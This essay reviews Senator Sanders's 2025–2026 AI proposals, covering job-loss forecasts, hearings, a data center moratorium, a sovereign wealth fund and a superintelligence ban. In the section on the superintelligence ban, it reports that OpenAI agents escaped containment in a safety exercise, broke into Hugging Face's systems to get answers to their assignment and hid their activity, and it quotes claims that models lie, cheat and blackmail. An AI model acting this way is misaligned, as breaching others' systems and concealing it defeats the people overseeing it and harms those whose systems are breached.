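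These records show that large employers want to use AI to do more with fewer people, but they don't support an estimate anywhere near 57 percent. JPMorgan's forecast, one of the most specific, comes to a staff reduction of about 2 percent a year in one division of the bank.

### The remedies

Sanders wanted workers to own and help run the companies that automate. Large companies would have to put at least 20 percent of their stock into employee funds over ten years, and workers would elect at least 45 percent of the board. Anyone laid off because of AI would receive severance in stock. The staff also proposed $10 billion in loans and other support to help employees buy their companies.

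To strengthen unions, Congress would let workers organize by signing cards, require employers to stay neutral, and repeal the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricts strikes and other union activity. Companies would have to report when automation caused a layoff. The list also included the 32-hour week, a robot tax, a $17 minimum wage, pensions, paid leave, better unemployment insurance and a ban on stock buybacks.

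The CHRO Association, which represents personnel chiefs, correctly observed that most of these proposals were not new. That also means someone who favors stronger unions or paid leave can support them even if the job forecast is badly wrong. Most surprisingly, the list left out the jobs guarantee, Sanders's main answer to automation in 2019. Stock and board seats give more to a company's employees than to people who can't get hired.

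### The October 2025 hearing

In 2024, Cassidy had asked for a hearing on AI and the economy, and as chair he could now call one. The full committee met on October 9, three days after Sanders released the report. Cassidy's opening remarks covered work, medicine, education and the danger of chatbots to children, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on AI's Impact on American Families*. He said there would be "disruption, no doubt," but that many people predicted AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. He wanted training for those jobs and safeguards for workers, but did not say what the safeguards should be.

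Sanders acknowledged that earlier technological revolutions had often created more jobs than they eliminated. But he said that many people who knew more about the subject "think that is not the case right now" (MeriTalk, 2025).

Schor, who supported Sanders's remedies, was more careful about the forecast than his staff. "We really do not know and will not for some time," she wrote. She cited a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study that found unemployment had risen most since 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. She also warned that some companies may blame AI because it is a socially acceptable reason for layoffs. By one count, employers had attributed 17,375 job cuts to AI so far that year.

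Pearson (2025), a former IBM executive, distinguished between displacing work and displacing workers. She expected AI to take over tasks such as data entry and routine coding, while companies hired people to train, test and audit the systems. She thought it was too early for new employment rules on AI because only 9.7 percent of American firms were using it in August 2025. But that share had risen from 3.7 percent two years earlier, so adoption was growing fast even though it was still low.

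The most useful testimony on why new jobs might not follow came from Aramayo (2025), president of a hospitality workers' union in Boston. He described self-checkout machines that had replaced beer sellers at Fenway Park, the city's baseball stadium, and borrowed Acemoglu's term "so-so" technologies for machines that do a job barely well enough. This is a problem for ITIF's argument because a machine that replaces a worker but saves very little money leaves little extra to spend elsewhere.

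Aramayo also offered evidence supporting Sanders's emphasis on unions. One hotel's software sent a housekeeper back and forth between two floors four times to clean 11 rooms. His union had negotiated agreements that allowed such software only to recommend an order of work. Contracts covering more than two-thirds of its members now required employers to bargain over new technology, though in several cases the union had to strike or threaten to strike to win them.

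In a letter to Cassidy, Sanders (2026) asked for a hearing at which Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, would explain why he wanted to replace workers with robots. The committee held another hearing on AI and the workforce on July 29, 2026, but Bezos was not a witness. That hearing was mostly about skills, according to ACTE (2026), an association for career and technical education.

### Hiring and pay in 2026

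The data for 2026 show a decline in office work but no general collapse in employment. In November, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall from the trend came mainly from reduced hiring. RAISE US is a nonprofit that promotes retraining, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

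An estimate like this depends heavily on the growth trend it assumes. Levanon, the chief economist of the same institute, had earlier found a gap twice as large in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. He extended to 2026 the 1.9 percent annual growth that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services had seen from 2015 to 2019. On his figures, a trend of 1.4 percent would reduce the gap from 3 million to about 1.7 million.

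The result also depends on which jobs are counted. AEI cited figures from The Economist showing that the United States had added about 3 million white-collar jobs since late 2022. That count covers managers and professionals across the economy, so it can rise while employment in Levanon's industries falls.

It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Employment in Levanon's industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, too late to have started the decline. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) also cites overhiring during the pandemic and the streamlining that followed. AI may well have become more important since then. But even if it caused the entire gap, 1.5 million jobs is less than a sixth of the yearly average in the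 staff's estimate. However, one year is too short to refute a ten-year forecast, especially if adoption speeds up.

Some evidence suggests that AI is affecting pay before employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Claude. In the most exposed occupations, real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners saw no significant change. The method can't rule out every other cause, but the result fits Sanders's argument about who gains from technology much better than it fits his staff's forecast.

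If AI hurts workers mainly by slowing hiring, several of Sanders's remedies will not help the people affected. A graduate whom no company hires gets no severance, employee stock or vote for the board, and will not be counted in the layoff reports that companies would have to file.

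## Whether to slow AI down: Sanders's proposals of 2026

The October 2025 staff report, which estimated that 97 million jobs could be lost, proposed ways to share the gains from AI, not to slow its development. Less than three months later, Sanders was calling for a moratorium on new data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. By September 2026 he wanted to ban the most capable systems. He was still worried about job losses, but now he also feared that people would lose control of AI.

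### Two reasons to slow down

In late 2025, Sanders wrote an op-ed for The Guardian, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, listing questions that he and his staff meant to answer. Most were familiar, such as who would own the technology and how people without an income would pay for housing. The last was whether AI threatened "human control of the planet." Sanders had recently held a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, who told him that AI would eventually become smarter than people. Sanders took the idea seriously but did not yet propose a remedy.

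Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on building data centers, according to Dahlkamp and Brugger (*Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, 2026). When he raised the idea on CNN on December 28, he was still talking mostly about economic insecurity and the ambitions of "the richest people in the world" (*Bernie Sanders criticizes AI as ‘the most consequential technology in humanity’*, 2025).

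In February 2026 Sanders went to California to meet industry leaders, with a particular focus on working people (VTDigger, 2026). He declined to name the executives he met. Afterwards he told an audience at Stanford University that the country needed to "slow this thing down" (Gambino, *‘Slow this thing down’*). Researchers he met on the trip had told him that AI companies were building a plane while flying it.

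He repeated that image in a Senate speech on February 25, which the Congressional Record printed as *Artificial Intelligence*. Sanders began with jobs, then discussed children who befriend chatbots, electricity demand, and the danger that AI could escape human control. Some of his numbers were rhetorical. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said the AI revolution would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Sanders multiplied the two figures to get "100 times the impact," although happening faster doesn't make a change bigger. His better argument was that the people building AI admit they do not fully understand how it makes decisions. He said a moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up."

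Job loss and loss of control need different remedies. If the problem is that billionaires will keep the profits, Congress can tax them and let the technology advance, but sharing the profits doesn't help if nobody can control the technology. Delay gives Congress time to work on both problems, which may explain why Sanders settled on it first.

### The data center moratorium

Sanders introduced the moratorium bill in the U.S. Senate on March 25, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, joined him in announcing it. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading data centers used to develop or run AI at scale. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or server racks that use a lot of power. That second test doesn't mention AI, so it would also cover some large scientific supercomputers.

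The bill would limit the growth of computing power without stopping AI development. Existing data centers could keep running, and companies could still train models in them.

The halt would end only after Congress had passed laws to do all of the following:

- have the government review and approve AI products before their release
- make sure that workers benefit, with policies to prevent job displacement and to share the companies' wealth with the public
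- keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, deny them subsidies, require union jobs, and let affected communities reject them

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Passing all of them would mean enacting a good part of Sanders's program, so the moratorium could last for many years. But while it lasted, companies that want to build would have a strong reason to support the laws.

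The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would apply to allies as well as China. It would make it harder for American companies to avoid the moratorium by building abroad, but it would not affect the chips that China makes for itself.

In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders's office cited support for slowing AI down from Hassabis and from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both men had made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too, but the bill's moratorium would take effect whether or not they did.

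Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat who represents Silicon Valley and appeared with Sanders at Stanford, opposed a moratorium. He wanted to "steer" AI and let data centers grow under a "Singapore model" that emphasizes renewable energy and efficient water use. That would address many local complaints about data centers, but not Sanders's fears about jobs or control.

A halt would also deprive construction workers of jobs while it lasted, including the union jobs that the bill would require afterwards. Sanders was now asking for work to stop, although as mayor of Burlington he had sided with unionized workers at a weapons plant against activists who wanted to blockade it.

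### The HELP Committee's small part

The moratorium bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In the HELP Committee, where Sanders was ranking member and could only request hearings, he asked that Jeff Bezos testify about replacing Amazon's workers with robots. The moratorium bill cites reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers. Sanders asked whether those people would "simply be thrown out on the street" to add to Bezos's fortune, according to Common Dreams.

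On April 16 Sanders held a news conference with union leaders, including the heads of the AFL-CIO (the largest American union federation), the United Auto Workers, and the two big teachers' unions. Shawn Fain of the auto workers compared the promises about AI to the "false promises of shared prosperity" made for the North American Free Trade Agreement, which Sanders had voted against in 1993. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO called a race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous," according to Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. She was objecting to the lack of protections, and a union can want those without wanting construction to stop.

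### A public stake in AI companies

In June Sanders returned to the question of how to share AI's gains. He told the Senate on June 1 that because AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity," its wealth should benefit humanity, according to Thomson Reuters. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on companies with AI businesses and at least $200 million in annual receipts. If a company also had other businesses, the public would get a stake only in the AI part, according to Broadband Breakfast.

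Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders valued the fund at $7 trillion and expected it to earn a 5 percent dividend. That would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 per American. Andrew Yang had proposed giving adults $1,000 every month. Sanders planned to use the fund later for health care, education and housing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026).

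The dividend figure is optimistic. If the other shareholders received the same rate on their half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. In his February speech, Sanders said that four AI companies were spending about $670 billion this year on data centers, so they would need a similar sum again for dividends.

The fund also fits awkwardly with the rest of his program. Investors value AI companies highly because they expect the companies to build much more powerful systems. A moratorium or a ban would lower those expectations and therefore the value of the fund. People receiving annual checks would also have a reason to oppose limits on AI.

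Sanders saw the stake as a form of control as well as a source of income. OpenAI had suggested a public wealth fund, but he wanted the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. The use of that power would depend on the fund's seven commissioners, whom the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm. A president who opposed limits on AI could therefore nominate people who agreed. The bill has not become law.

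### From a request to a ban

In July the public learned that more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped containment during a safety exercise. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Anthropic and Meta then reported similar escapes by their own models.

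On August 10 Sanders wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to pause development. He reminded them that their companies had promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their ability to keep it safe. "In the interest of humanity, stand by your word," he wrote in the letter, which Common Dreams quoted. He added that if they did not act, he and his Senate colleagues would.

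The July breach was strong evidence that OpenAI could not reliably contain its models, even in a test. It was weaker evidence that AI would threaten humanity's survival, because the agents were trying to complete an assignment. But Sanders was right that the companies' promises were unreliable, since each company decides for itself when its technology has become too dangerous.

Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and they released the text on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before deploying them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’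 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty," which usually means dissolution.

Some people in the industry supported the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

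The scope of the ban depends on how superintelligence is defined. Sanders described it on X as "an artificial mind smarter than any human." But the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covers systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, the permanent ban could apply to a model that had already been released.

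### The objections

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) found a bigger problem in the bill's wording, which would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One trait is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Yet the sponsors said in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the six traits.

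The list also includes the ability to deceive people. Sanders had told the Senate in February that AI "can lie. It can cheat. It can even blackmail," so by his own account the leading models would already be illegal under his bill.

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by altering it. But it is unclear how a developer would remove a general model's ability to deceive people without making it much less useful. The sponsors may well want today's most powerful models off the market, in which case they should say so plainly. Otherwise, they need a narrower list.

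In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that then does the same. He thought some Republicans might support it. The magazine Reason pointed out that the September bill uses the term once and never defines it, so the sponsors would have to write a definition. The concern is real, however. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

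ITIF (2026), the think tank that had criticized the 2025 staff report, made the broadest case against slowing down. It argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, while many of the worst dangers remain speculative. In its view, a ban would give up those benefits without making anyone safer, because China would keep building. If superintelligence is dangerous, it would be just as dangerous built there, and the United States would also have given up its lead. President Trump said at the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

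Sanders's best reply is in his February speech, in which he said that building "an AI that destroys the planet" was not a race anyone should win. Being first helps only if the winner can control what it has built. An American lead offers little protection if Sanders is right that nobody can, but ITIF's argument is very strong if he is wrong.

Sanders also argued that the United States and China could cooperate, and the bill would direct the government to seek an international ban. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan was "smart enough to understand that he had to sit down with Gorbachev" and negotiate a nuclear treaty. But Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to give up weapons together, with inspections, so the comparison supports a treaty better than it supports a pause that the United States would begin without one. Khanna was closer to the precedent when he called for "an agreement with China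 on basic inspections and safety standards."

Some critics of the bill still wanted strict regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, favored a federal AI agency and thought a temporary pause might be necessary. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he objected to a permanent, unilateral ban and said the proposal neglected the harm AI does now. He preferred to let companies build more powerful systems only after they had shown an independent authority that they could control them. This seems the better design because it gives companies a reason to solve the safety problem, though it would need an authority able to tell whether they had solved it.

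Others argued that talk of an apocalypse hypes the industry, and that politicians should focus on AI's effects on ordinary life. Companies benefit when people believe their products are immensely powerful, but few would welcome a ban, and Sanders had kept talking about jobs, privacy and children.

### The December speech and the new Senate

On December 2, 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency." Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the statement had no legal force, since only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. No vote followed the speech, and the superintelligence bill had not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September.

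Sanders still mentioned job losses in the speech, but he gave the greatest weight to human survival. He acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). This is reasonable for extinction, where even a small chance matters a great deal. But it supports a ban only if the ban makes extinction less likely, and ITIF's point about China is that it might not.

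Sanders also said that recent outages at banks and airlines might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns," although the administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. He had firmer evidence that voters were unhappy, since in November they had approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, by Giella's count. Sanders called this "an unmistakable message," but voters can oppose a data center because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills and still want AI to advance.

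Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the same elections, and Sanders is set to chair the HELP Committee again in January 2027. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends, so he plans to reintroduce the pause and the ban next year, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026). Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals.

Chairing HELP will not give Sanders control over those bills. New versions would probably go to Commerce again, and the tax behind the wealth fund falls under the Finance Committee. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Trump has denounced a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and even progressives such as Khanna disagree with Sanders about a moratorium.

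As chair, Sanders could bring the 32-hour week back before the committee, along with a requirement that companies report layoffs caused by automation. He could also schedule the hearing on Amazon's robots that he asked for in 2026. If Bezos declined to come, Sanders could schedule a subpoena vote, as he had done to get the heads of Starbucks, Johnson & Johnson and Merck to appear.
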